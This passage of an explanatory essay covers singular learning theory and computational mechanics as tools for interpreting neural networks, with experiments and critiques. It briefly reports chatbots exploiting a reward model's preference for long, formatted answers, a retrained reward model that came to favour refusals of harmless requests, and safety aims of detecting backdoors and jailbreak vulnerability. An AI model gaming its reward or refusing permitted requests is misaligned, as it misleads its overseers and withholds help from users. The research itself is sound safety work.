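The area for the bowl is $\pi\varepsilon$. For the cross it is $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$, which shrinks far more slowly. Watanabe showed that the volume always follows the same kind of law:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

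The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is its multiplicity. The bowl has $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$, while the cross has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. A bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda = d/2$, so in a regular model the coefficient is half the number of parameters. In a singular model it can be much lower. When researchers measure it around one trained network, they call it the local learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues also interpret it as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters in order to halve an error that is already small.

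### Resolution of singularities

Nobody can read off the exponent for a complicated loss by looking at it. Watanabe's solution was a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka had published in 1964, on the resolution of singularities. It guarantees that near any point, a suitable change of coordinates turns a function of this kind into a plain product of powers, $u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots$, times a factor that never reaches zero. The change of coordinates also stretches volumes, by a factor $u_1^{h_1}u_2^{h_2}\cdots$. After that the integral is easy, and

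$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j + 1}{2k_j}$$

where $m$ is the number of coordinates that tie for the minimum. The cross is already a product. Each parameter has $k = 1$ and $h = 0$, so each gives $1/2$, and the tie makes $m = 2$. For the bowl, put $w_1 = u$ and $w_2 = uv$. The loss becomes $u^2(1+v^2)$ and areas stretch by $u$, so $k = 1$, $h = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. A third example, $w_1^2w_2^4$, comes from Lau and colleagues. Its parameters give $1/2$ and $1/4$, so $\lambda = 1/4$.

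*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) credits Watanabe as the first to connect resolution of singularities with statistical learning. Resolution of singularities is a very clear case of an imported theorem, since someone without algebraic geometry could have suspected the volume law but would have had trouble proving it.

### Fit against complexity

A Bayesian learner starts with some probability on every parameter setting and, after $n$ examples, multiplies the probability of each setting by $e^{-nL_n}$, where $L_n$ is its average loss on those examples. The result is the posterior. To find out how much of it lies near a minimum $w^*$, one adds up these weights over the neighbourhood. Minus the logarithm of that sum is the free energy, a name taken from physics, and Watanabe's formula for it is

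$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

plus terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The posterior favours regions with low free energy. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises complexity.

Suppose one landscape contains both a bowl and a cross, equally deep and equally likely beforehand. If we compute the integrals exactly, the learner's odds in favor of the cross are 37 to 1 after 100 examples, 630 to 1 after 10,000 and 8,900 to 1 after a million. So when two solutions fit equally well, the more degenerate one becomes increasingly probable as the number of examples grows.

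If the bowl fits slightly better, with a loss 0.001 lower per example, its advantage grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty for complexity grows only about as fast as $\log n$. The learner gives the cross more weight until about 6,200 examples, but by 10,000 it gives the bowl 35 times as much weight as the cross. A learner of this kind should therefore move in stages from simple, inaccurate solutions to more complex, accurate ones, switching quite abruptly.

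### Measuring the coefficient with noise

No one can resolve the singularities of a transformer by hand, so Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by shaking the network. They start from the trained parameters $w^*$ and take many small steps. Each step combines a push downhill on a small batch of data, a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise. Then they compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

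$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\beta$, the inverse temperature, weakens the effect of the loss so that the noise can move the parameters over a wider region. The theoretically recommended value is $\beta = 1/\log n$. In a quadratic bowl, each direction raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$ and so contributes $1/2$ to the estimate, the correct value. A flat direction contributes nothing, and a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes $1/4$.

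Lau and colleagues could test this on deep linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear function, because mathematicians have worked out their true coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. For transformers there is no true value to compare with, and a good deal can go wrong:

- The formula assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, but researchers mostly apply it in the middle of training, when it probably isn't.
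- The theorems which guarantee that this sort of sampling converges make assumptions that neural networks may not satisfy.
- The answer depends on settings that should not matter. Urdshals and colleagues found that the recommended $\beta$ did not give stable estimates for language models, so they used another.
- The values look much too small. Models with millions to billions of parameters came out with coefficients in the hundreds.

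A formula from the same paper illustrates the last problem. Rounding the parameters to save memory should leave a need for about $\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ bits per parameter. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a coefficient of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, that is less than a millionth of a bit, far less than any rounding scheme achieves. Users of the method therefore rely on comparisons. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, say they can't guarantee the values but have reason to believe that the values rank parts of a network correctly.

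### The mathematician and the physicists

Daniel Murfet, who leads much of this work, came from pure mathematics. The University of Melbourne's *Dr Daniel Murfet* lists research interests in algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and topological field theories, and papers on subjects such as matrix factorisations. Murfet writes in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* of turning to statistical learning theory last and leaving academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. The nonprofit announced itself in October 2023 as an AI safety organisation using "deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences". Two of its other co-founders, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, trained in theoretical physics.

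Murfet's training in algebraic geometry let him read a literature that is hard to follow without it. The experiments use very little algebraic geometry and rely on concepts that a physicist would recognise, such as free energy, temperature and small random fluctuations around an equilibrium.

Even with the theorem, the group lacked a way to get a number from a real network, and finding one took ordinary engineering. The theory confines the sampling to a small ball around $w^*$, which is hard to enforce, so Lau and colleagues replaced the ball with a pull towards $w^*$. Standard samplers need the whole dataset at every step, so they switched to one that uses small batches. Someone also had to find settings that kept it stable. Apparently nobody on the team had to do all of this work alone. For the paper on compression, Lau developed the theory, and Urdshals implemented and ran the compression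 experiments. Van Wingerden ran the first searches for good settings and managed the computing infrastructure, while Hoogland worked on code, writing and figures. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU.

### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the stages that the free-energy formula suggests. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a model with about 50,000 parameters that had to infer a linear relation from examples in its input. They estimated the local learning coefficient at many checkpoints and drew a stage boundary wherever its curve briefly levelled off. They checked what the models could do at each stage only after drawing these boundaries.

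Most of the boundaries marked a change in what the model was learning. The language model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common short phrases. In the next two stages it built induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The smaller model first learned to give the best answer possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, then specialised in the kind of problem it had seen in training. Repeating the training from different random starting points produced similar stages. In the smaller model, ordinary measures of curvature did not show the boundaries clearly.

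The evidence is correlational, and two curves that both bend during training will often bend near each other. The coefficient also fell in some stages, although in the simplest version of the theory it should rise as the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues seem to have become more cautious. They changed "drives" in the title to "and" for the published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), which calls the evidence "suggestive".

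Wang and colleagues then measured the coefficients of individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer language model, by perturbing only one head's parameters at a time. This method takes the heads as given, whereas other researchers have used degeneracy to look for a network's natural components. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves over training, the groups matched the heads' functions. Heads with low coefficients carried out simple procedures such as induction or closing brackets. Heads with high coefficients had memorised many phrases, and the coefficient rose with the number of phrases memorised.

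The team also replaced the general text with computer code. Two induction heads that had looked nearly identical now differed, which suggested that one had specialised in patterns common in code. When the team removed each head in turn, that head mattered more for predicting punctuation and special characters. This is better evidence than a match between curves, because the measurement came first and suggested something that the removal test could have contradicted. The same measurements led the team to a circuit that nobody had described, in which heads in both layers combine to predict longer phrases.

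Two papers from 2026 test the theory in settings where researchers can calculate more. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended it to agents that learn from rewards. They replaced loss with regret, the reward an agent gives up by not acting optimally, and proved that the coefficient still governs where the posterior concentrates. In agents that learned to move around a simple grid, regret fell in steps and the coefficient rose in steps, as predicted.

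Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They treat memorising and generalising as two valleys with similarly low training loss, and propose that the network ends up in the more degenerate one. They derived exact formulas for the coefficients of shallow networks that square their inputs. In experiments, the estimated coefficient tracked the onset of generalisation, and its path was related to the severity of the delay in generalising. This complements the account based on rotating numbers around a clock, which describes what a network has learned but doesn't explain why training should favour it. A preference for one valley doesn't by itself explain the length of the delay, because it doesn't determine how long the network takes to get there from the other.

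### Susceptibilities and the largest models

A single number per network, or even per head, is a coarse summary. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, took a more detailed measurement from physics. A magnet's susceptibility is how strongly it responds to a weak magnetic field, and a physicist can calculate it from how much the magnetisation fluctuates when there is no field. The version for networks works in the same way. While the noise shakes the network, one tracks some quantity of interest $\phi$ along with the loss $\ell_z$ on a single training example $z$. The susceptibility is

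$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_z - L\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss over all the data. Suppose $\phi$ is the loss on a test. If it tends to rise and fall together with the loss on $z$, then giving $z$ more weight in training should lower it. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, Baker and colleagues found that these responses separated induction heads from heads that memorise phrases. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, sorted tokens by their susceptibilities in a model with 14 million parameters and found 510 groups that people could interpret. About half of these matched features that a more established interpretability method had found. The groups still held together when the team measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

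Urdshals and colleagues ran what is probably the largest test of the local learning coefficient itself, using the Pythia family of language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher coefficients tolerated less rounding, as the theory predicts, and the relation was almost exactly linear over large parts of training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coefficient rises steadily during training in nearly all these models, and anything else that rises steadily would fit about as well. Plotting the same results against the number of training steps gives curves of a similar shape.

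Susceptibilities have been scaled a little further, to a model with 9 billion parameters, in the work that comes closest to a successful prediction about safety. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) studied a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can push the chatbot towards good ones. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, and chatbots learn to exploit this. The model had been trained on 74,508 pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. The team calculated how each pair affected the loss on three sets of test questions: easy ones, where the right answer is also the longer or more formatted one; normal ones, where the two answers match in style; and hard ones, where the wrong answer looks better. They then ran the calculation backwards to find weights for the training pairs that should make style matter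 less, and trained the model again. This method, called patterning, had previously worked only in small transformers on artificial tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Hard questions | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| All questions | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Harmless requests, easy questions | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| A second benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

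The middle column shows that the retrained model relied less on style, with almost no loss overall. As a serious side effect, it became much worse at preferring an answer to a refusal on harmless requests. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected that the problem came from 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a much longer answer to a short refusal. The calculation had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, presumably because they look like a preference for length. When the team reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, about two-thirds of the damage disappeared and the improvement on hard questions remained. Setting fifteen targets, one for each kind of question at each level of difficulty, avoided the side effect without this correction but did worse on the second benchmark.

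So the measurements predicted which way retraining would move the model, and helped the team find the cause of a safety problem and repair most of it. But the team used the same benchmark to set the targets and to measure success, and chose its settings partly by looking at the second one. The calculation is also valid only for small changes in weights, and these changes were large enough to make the weights of 18 per cent of the pairs negative in the fifteen-target version. The team handled those pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The measurements took about 2,000 hours on top-end GPUs. SteerRM, a rival method that needs no retraining, gained up to 13.2 points on hard questions for a different model, compared with 14.2 here. The weights carry over to other models in the same family, including one with 27 billion parameters, where accuracy on hard questions rose by 13.6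 points without any new measurements. In a model from another family, the gain was only 2.8 points.

How much credit singular learning theory deserves is also debatable. The covariance formula holds for any Bayesian model, including one whose loss surface is a perfect bowl, and statisticians have used related calculations, called influence functions, for decades. Singular learning theory contributes a proof that the estimates converge to the right values in singular models as the amount of data grows. The success therefore better supports borrowing linear response from physics than borrowing resolution of singularities from algebraic geometry.

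### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. The free-energy formula implies that a learner will tend towards solutions that are simple by the standard of its own parameters, but wrong answers could be simple by that standard. Skalse's example is a machine with 15 parameters that can represent only polynomials of degree four. It has more parameters than it needs and satisfies the theory's assumptions, but nobody would expect it to generalise as neural networks do. On Skalse's view, an explanation has to show why the standard built into neural networks suits real data so well, and the theory takes that standard as given.

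One commenter replied that even Skalse's machine is biased towards some functions, because many more parameter settings produce the zero function than produce most others, and that one would have to calculate the coefficients before deciding which functions are simple for it. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, accepted that the theory currently falls short of what people want from a theory of deep learning, but thought that critics should present this as a gap and not as a refutation. The theory's one direct result about generalisation is that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data shrinks as $\lambda/n$. This gives a prediction to anyone who knows $\lambda$, but it leaves open why $\lambda$ is low for the functions that matter.

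Skalse seems to be right about this. The objection weakens the experiments less than the larger hopes for the theory, because researchers can use a measure of complexity to detect a change inside a network even if nobody knows why simple networks generalise.

### Bayesian learners and trained networks

Watanabe's theorems describe how a Bayesian posterior over all parameter settings behaves as the amount of data grows. Training instead follows a single path through parameter space, and a network can get stuck in a region that would no longer hold much of the posterior probability. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general connection between the two processes "remains to be understood".

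The defence of the analogy between Bayesian learning and ordinary training is mostly empirical. In very small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), Murfet and coauthors had earlier found abrupt switches between the same kinds of solution in both. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum, changes that engineers believe push training towards simpler solutions. Each time, the coefficient fell and accuracy on new images rose. The staircases of Elliott and colleagues also came from ordinary training. These results make the analogy useful for choosing experiments, but they don't show when it will fail.

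Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The formulas become exact only as the data become infinite, and in a network with very many parameters the error at any realistic amount of data could be enormous. The singularity must also be exact. Suppose the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2 + 10^{-6}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The last term is too small to notice with 10,000 examples, so the valley behaves like a cross, which has a coefficient of $1/2$. But the theory defines the coefficient in the limit of infinite data, where the valley is a bowl and the coefficient is 1.

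Murfet and Zhongtian Chen's partial answer is that temperature works like the resolution of a microscope. At a suitable setting, the sampler does not detect details as fine as that last term and measures the degeneracy that matters at the chosen scale. The difficulty is then justifying that scale.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, outside the group that developed these methods. They first used ablations and similar tests to identify 26 heads and other components that the model uses to close brackets correctly. Then they examined the loss around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

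With standard settings, the sampler moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull towards the trained network strong enough to prevent this left an estimate that reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore discarded any sample that noticeably changed the predictions. In the remaining region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. The first correction to ordinary curvature was typically 0.03 per cent of the estimate, so a calculation that ignored singularities would have given nearly the same number. The count of constrained directions also kept growing as they made the measurement finer.

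Other results were more favorable to the theory. Estimates of the coefficient ranked the 144 components much as removing them did, with a correlation of 0.64, though this fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the team had not worked out which components matter. The estimates from the sampler that strayed too far also changed as the model learned to track how far back the last unclosed bracket was, which no strictly local measurement detected. This might also explain why Hoogland and colleagues saw stages that curvature missed. The standard estimator may well carry useful information about a wider part of the landscape, but in that case the theorem about $\varepsilon$ shrinking to zero doesn't explain why it works. Ji and colleagues studied one model on one artificial task, so other networks could behave differently.

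### From theory to safety work

Timaeus once listed the safety uses it wanted to investigate: assessing how easily someone could undo a model's safety training, how vulnerable the model is to jailbreaks, whether it contains a hidden backdoor, and the risk that someone could smuggle out its parameters. Repairing the reward model is a more modest achievement than any of these would be. Outside reviewers value the coefficient mainly as a research tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, credits it with revealing transitions in training and distinguishing models with the same loss. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the programme as allied work toward the same fundamental account of learning, using different tools.

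*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) defends the slow route by comparing AI to steam engines, which engineers built before they had the science to prevent disasters. The comparison supports having a theory, but not this one in particular. Coefficient Giving has nevertheless made a large grant to people involved in this work. In 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute founded a nonprofit, now called Resolution, which Clark (2026) reported on in *Import AI 461* under its first name, Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it has $108 million to start with and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

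The new organisation, Resolution, thinks singular learning theory might identify when and where to intervene in training, but not how the model should behave. For that, it looks to scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

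## Predicting how transformers represent uncertainty, with a theory from physics

Computational mechanics predicts what a researcher will find among a network's activations, at least for networks trained on very simple data. Singular learning theory can help rank networks by complexity, but it doesn't make this kind of prediction. Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, describes computational mechanics as a sub-field of physics that studies how to predict random processes. James Crutchfield and others developed it to find the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. In 2024, researchers used it to work out an intricate shape that should appear inside a small transformer, then trained the transformer and found the shape.

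### Keeping track of a hidden state

A hidden Markov process has internal states that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a symbol and may change state, with fixed probabilities. The best an observer can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after each symbol. Researchers call this list a belief state, and it contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

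Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it prints 1 with probability 0.8 if it is in A and 0.2 if it is in B, and otherwise prints 0. It then switches to the other state with probability 0.1. An observer who has seen no output gives each state a probability of 0.5. Then the machine prints a 1.

- The chance that the machine was in A and printed 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For B it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
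- These add up to 0.5, and dividing by that total gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.
- The machine may have switched since, so the chance that it is in A now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A second 1 raises this to 0.84, and a 0 after that lowers it to 0.55. The order matters. After 0, 1, 1 the chance of A is 0.77, so an observer who only counted the 1s would predict worse. The general rule is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

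where $\eta$ is the belief state before the symbol $x$ and $\eta'$ the belief state after it. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the machine above,

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.37, 0.13), which becomes (0.74, 0.26).

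Engineers have long used this rule in speech recognition, so it isn't specific to physics. Computational mechanics adds theorems about which differences between past sequences an optimal predictor has to remember. It also studies the set of all belief states an observer of a process can reach, and this set can be far more complicated than the process.

### A fractal inside a triangle

Mess3, the process in the 2024 experiment, has three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that belongs to its current state with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

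A belief about Mess3 consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete ignorance. An observer's belief starts at the centre and moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), close to the first corner, after an A. If a B follows, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the observer instead sees B first and then A, it becomes (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

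Seeing an A squeezes the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted triangle near the first corner, and B and C do the same near the other two. Each further letter squeezes the result again, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. Three hidden states therefore lead to an unlimited number of belief states.

### The experiment

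Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. It took up to ten letters as input and represented each position with 64 numbers. Training ran for a million steps, each using 64 new sequences. The training data contained only the letters, not the hidden states.

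The researchers then ran every possible sequence through the network, recorded the last layer's activations, and calculated the correct belief state for each sequence. They used linear regression to find the map from 64 activations to three probabilities that came closest to the correct beliefs. Interpretability researchers call such a fitted map a linear probe. When the team plotted the probe's output, the fractal appeared in fine detail. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical probability was off by about 0.02 or less.

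A regression with enough adjustable numbers can find almost any pattern, but this map has only 195 to place tens of thousands of sequences, so a good fit is unlikely to be due to chance. A map fitted on a random 20 per cent of the data did about as well on the other 80 per cent. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved steadily during training, so the detail wasn't there from the start.

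In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), Farrugia-Roberts, at the University of Oxford, repeated the experiment with 16 transformers and ten times as much training. The probe's error fell together with the prediction error, and both roughly followed power laws. But in a single run ten times longer still, the probe's error began to rise after about 30 million steps and then seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute the exact beliefs, so this one may have been settling on a close approximation.

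### Why next-token prediction doesn't make this obvious

The result on Mess3 is less surprising than it looks, because the belief state in that process is a linear function of the next-letter probabilities. A network that predicts the next letter well has to contain something equivalent to those probabilities, so finding the triangle doesn't show that the network tracks anything more.

In other processes, two belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that a random digit comes next. An observer who sees 1, 0 can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 comes next. Both observers give the next digit an even chance of being 1. But the first knows that the digit after that will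 be 0, while for the second it will be 1 with probability 0.75.

Training rewards a network only for predicting the next symbol. A theorem from computational mechanics shows that a recurrent network must still keep these two cases apart, because it can't recover the difference once it discards it. A transformer can look at all the earlier symbols again, so the theorem doesn't settle what a transformer will represent at each position.

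Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that outputs two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-digit prediction. The distances between beliefs in the network closely matched those between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match). Distances between next-digit predictions matched them much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$), so the network represented more than its next-digit prediction.

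However, the team could find this geometry only by joining the activations of all the layers, as no single layer contained it, including the last. This agrees with the theory, which doesn't specify where the beliefs should be, and the last layer can drop whatever doesn't affect the next digit. It is still weaker evidence than the Mess3 result, because the regression had only 36 belief states to place, and joining the layers gave it several times as many activations to use as a single layer would.

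The map didn't have to be linear either. Someone has since set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it solves the three-digit task perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Training evidently favours the linear arrangement, and the theory doesn't explain why.

### What the researchers brought with them

Adam Shai came to this work from neuroscience. He has a doctorate from Caltech and spent more than a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford, according to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*. His teammates Paul Riechers and Sarah Marzen brought the expertise in computational mechanics. Riechers had published on it with Crutchfield by 2018, and Marzen had published a study of Mess3 with Crutchfield in a physics journal in 2017. Shai and Riechers later founded Simplex, a research organisation that applies the theory to AI systems.

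Machine learning researchers had already come close to parts of this result. They had found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board, which is the belief state for that game because it determines which moves can follow. An earlier Bayesian account of learning systems also had much the same structure as the one from computational mechanics. Without the physicists, somebody would probably have found belief states in transformers eventually, but would have been much less likely to look for a fractal. Deriving a detailed shape beforehand and then finding it is a far stricter test of a theory than explaining a pattern after noticing it.

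### How attention approximates the update

The update rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, and each new belief depends on the last. Attention works in parallel, adding up contributions from all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best belief would be if each earlier letter could only add its own separate correction. For Mess3, they found that a letter $n$ places back should count in proportion to

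$$(1 - 3x)^n$$

where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With $x = 0.15$, the weights for one, two and three places back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17.

In a one-layer transformer, the attention weights followed this curve closely. The formula also predicted the fractal formed by the activations just after attention, which differs from the one that correct beliefs produce. The small network that follows attention then transformed it into nearly the correct fractal, but nobody has a theory of that step.

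The formula also predicted that a transformer with a single attention head would fail when $x$ is more than a third. The process then tends to leave its state, and $1 - 3x$ is negative, so a letter counts against its own state one step later and in favour of it two steps later. A single head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This is probably the best evidence that the theory describes how these networks work, because it links a property of the data to a specific part of the network and to its performance.

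The formula has a narrow range, though. It worked best when the process emitted the letter for its state with probability 0.2 to 0.6, but the process behind the original fractal used 0.85. *Constrained belief updates and geometric structures* reports that the formula seemingly fails on the three-digit process, where an earlier digit carries information only in combination with another one. The formula adds corrections one digit at a time, so it misses this information.

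### Many hidden states in a few dimensions

The number of dimensions required is a more serious obstacle to using the theory on language. Each hidden state beyond the first adds a dimension to the belief geometry. In 2024 Shai and colleagues concluded that a model with the lowest possible loss probably needs as many dimensions as the simplest generator of its data has states. For language, that would be far more dimensions than any real model has.

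Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, showed that this requirement was too strict. They ran five independent processes, each with three dimensions of hidden state, and combined their outputs at each step into a single token from a set of 432. Treated as one process, the system has $3^5 = 243$ dimensions, and beliefs about it vary in 242 of them. An observer who tracks the five parts separately needs $5 \times 2 = 10$. In a transformer trained on these tokens, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in activations, and each part occupied its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. The result was similar in a network 480 dimensions wide, which had room for all 242.

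The team then replaced some tokens at random, which makes the parts depend on each other, so tracking them separately is slightly inaccurate. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions as training further reduced the loss. So transformers seem to learn to track the parts separately first, even when this makes their predictions less accurate. If that also holds for language, people might be able to study a huge belief geometry one small piece at a time. But these experiments used parts whose hidden state can be read off from their next output, so they don't test whether networks also separate information about the more distant future.

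Other sequences would take infinitely many ordinary hidden states to generate, but can be represented in a few dimensions using mathematics like that of quantum theory. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks and transformers trained on such sequences learn these compact representations, though they don't use physical quantum effects to do so. The theory had initially implied that activations should always lie inside a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and this finding corrected that. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) has since extended the theory to agents that act as well as observe.

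### What a probe can and can't establish

A linear probe can find information that the network never uses. Any network that reads letters will contain traces of the last few, and the belief state for Mess3 depends mostly on recent letters. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

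Shuffling the beliefs only partly answers this objection, because it shows that the activations carry information about the right beliefs but not that the network relies on it. A better reply, from Simplex (2025), is that the shapes also appear without a probe. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, without using any information about beliefs. Plotting the activations along those directions revealed the predicted fractals in Piotrowski and colleagues' transformers. A random trace would be unlikely to dominate the activations this way. The strongest reply would be to change the belief inside a network and see whether its predictions change to match, which researchers have now done in language models.

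### Tests on language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V, generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. The team designed 30 of these processes for the study, so they were almost certainly absent from the models' training data. The models received no further training and had to infer each process from its string. Their predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

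Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that it also follows from the theory that a model should learn from its prompt in this way. When training text comes from many sources, a good predictor needs beliefs about which source it is reading and about that source's hidden state. Its predictions can therefore get worse before they get better. Suppose the possible sources are 29 coins, with chances of heads from 1/30 to 29/30, and the coin in use is fair. Before any toss, the best prediction is a 50 per cent chance of heads, and the expected loss is 0.69. After one head, the best prediction for another is 66 per cent, and the expected loss rises to 0.74. Simplex saw this temporary rise in trained networks. Simplex also suggests that a language model might treat different personas as different sources, so a prompt would shift its beliefs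 about who is writing.

In Balcells and colleagues' experiment, linear probes recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99 in the best layer for each process. For two of the four families of processes, this was better than is possible from the next-letter probabilities alone. The team then replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those for a different belief. The models' predictions moved to match the new belief, and were sometimes more accurate than those of the unmodified models. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

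This is the clearest evidence so far that large models use something like a belief state, but it has gaps. The most thoroughly reported model predicted only about as well as an ideal observer who remembers the last three to five letters. The probes also did surprisingly well when the team used simpler strings with no long-range structure, so part of the high $R^2$ comes from traces of recent letters. Because a belief includes a prediction for the next letter, replacing the belief may have worked only through that prediction. Balcells and colleagues could change the rest of the belief separately, but couldn't determine whether it affects later predictions.

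The strings were also not language. Any body of text fits a hidden Markov process if one allows infinitely many states, but nobody can write that process down, so researchers can't use the theory to work out which shape to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Levinson, with support from Simplex, searched for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in the language model Gemma-2-9B as it read ordinary web text. Levinson started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, and found 13 promising groups of features. If a group encodes a real mixture of possibilities, a point's position in the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature does.

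Five of the 13 groups passed this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. With only three random groups, all of them would fail about a quarter of the time even if random groups passed as often as the others. In one of the five, the corners seemed to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person writing, and pushing the activations towards a corner sometimes changed the text to match. But the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unaltered text, and one of the random groups responded to pushing almost as strongly. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Confirming them would require natural text in which the hidden state is known at every point, and no such dataset exists yet.

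## Splitting a network into parts by theory, on small models and on language models

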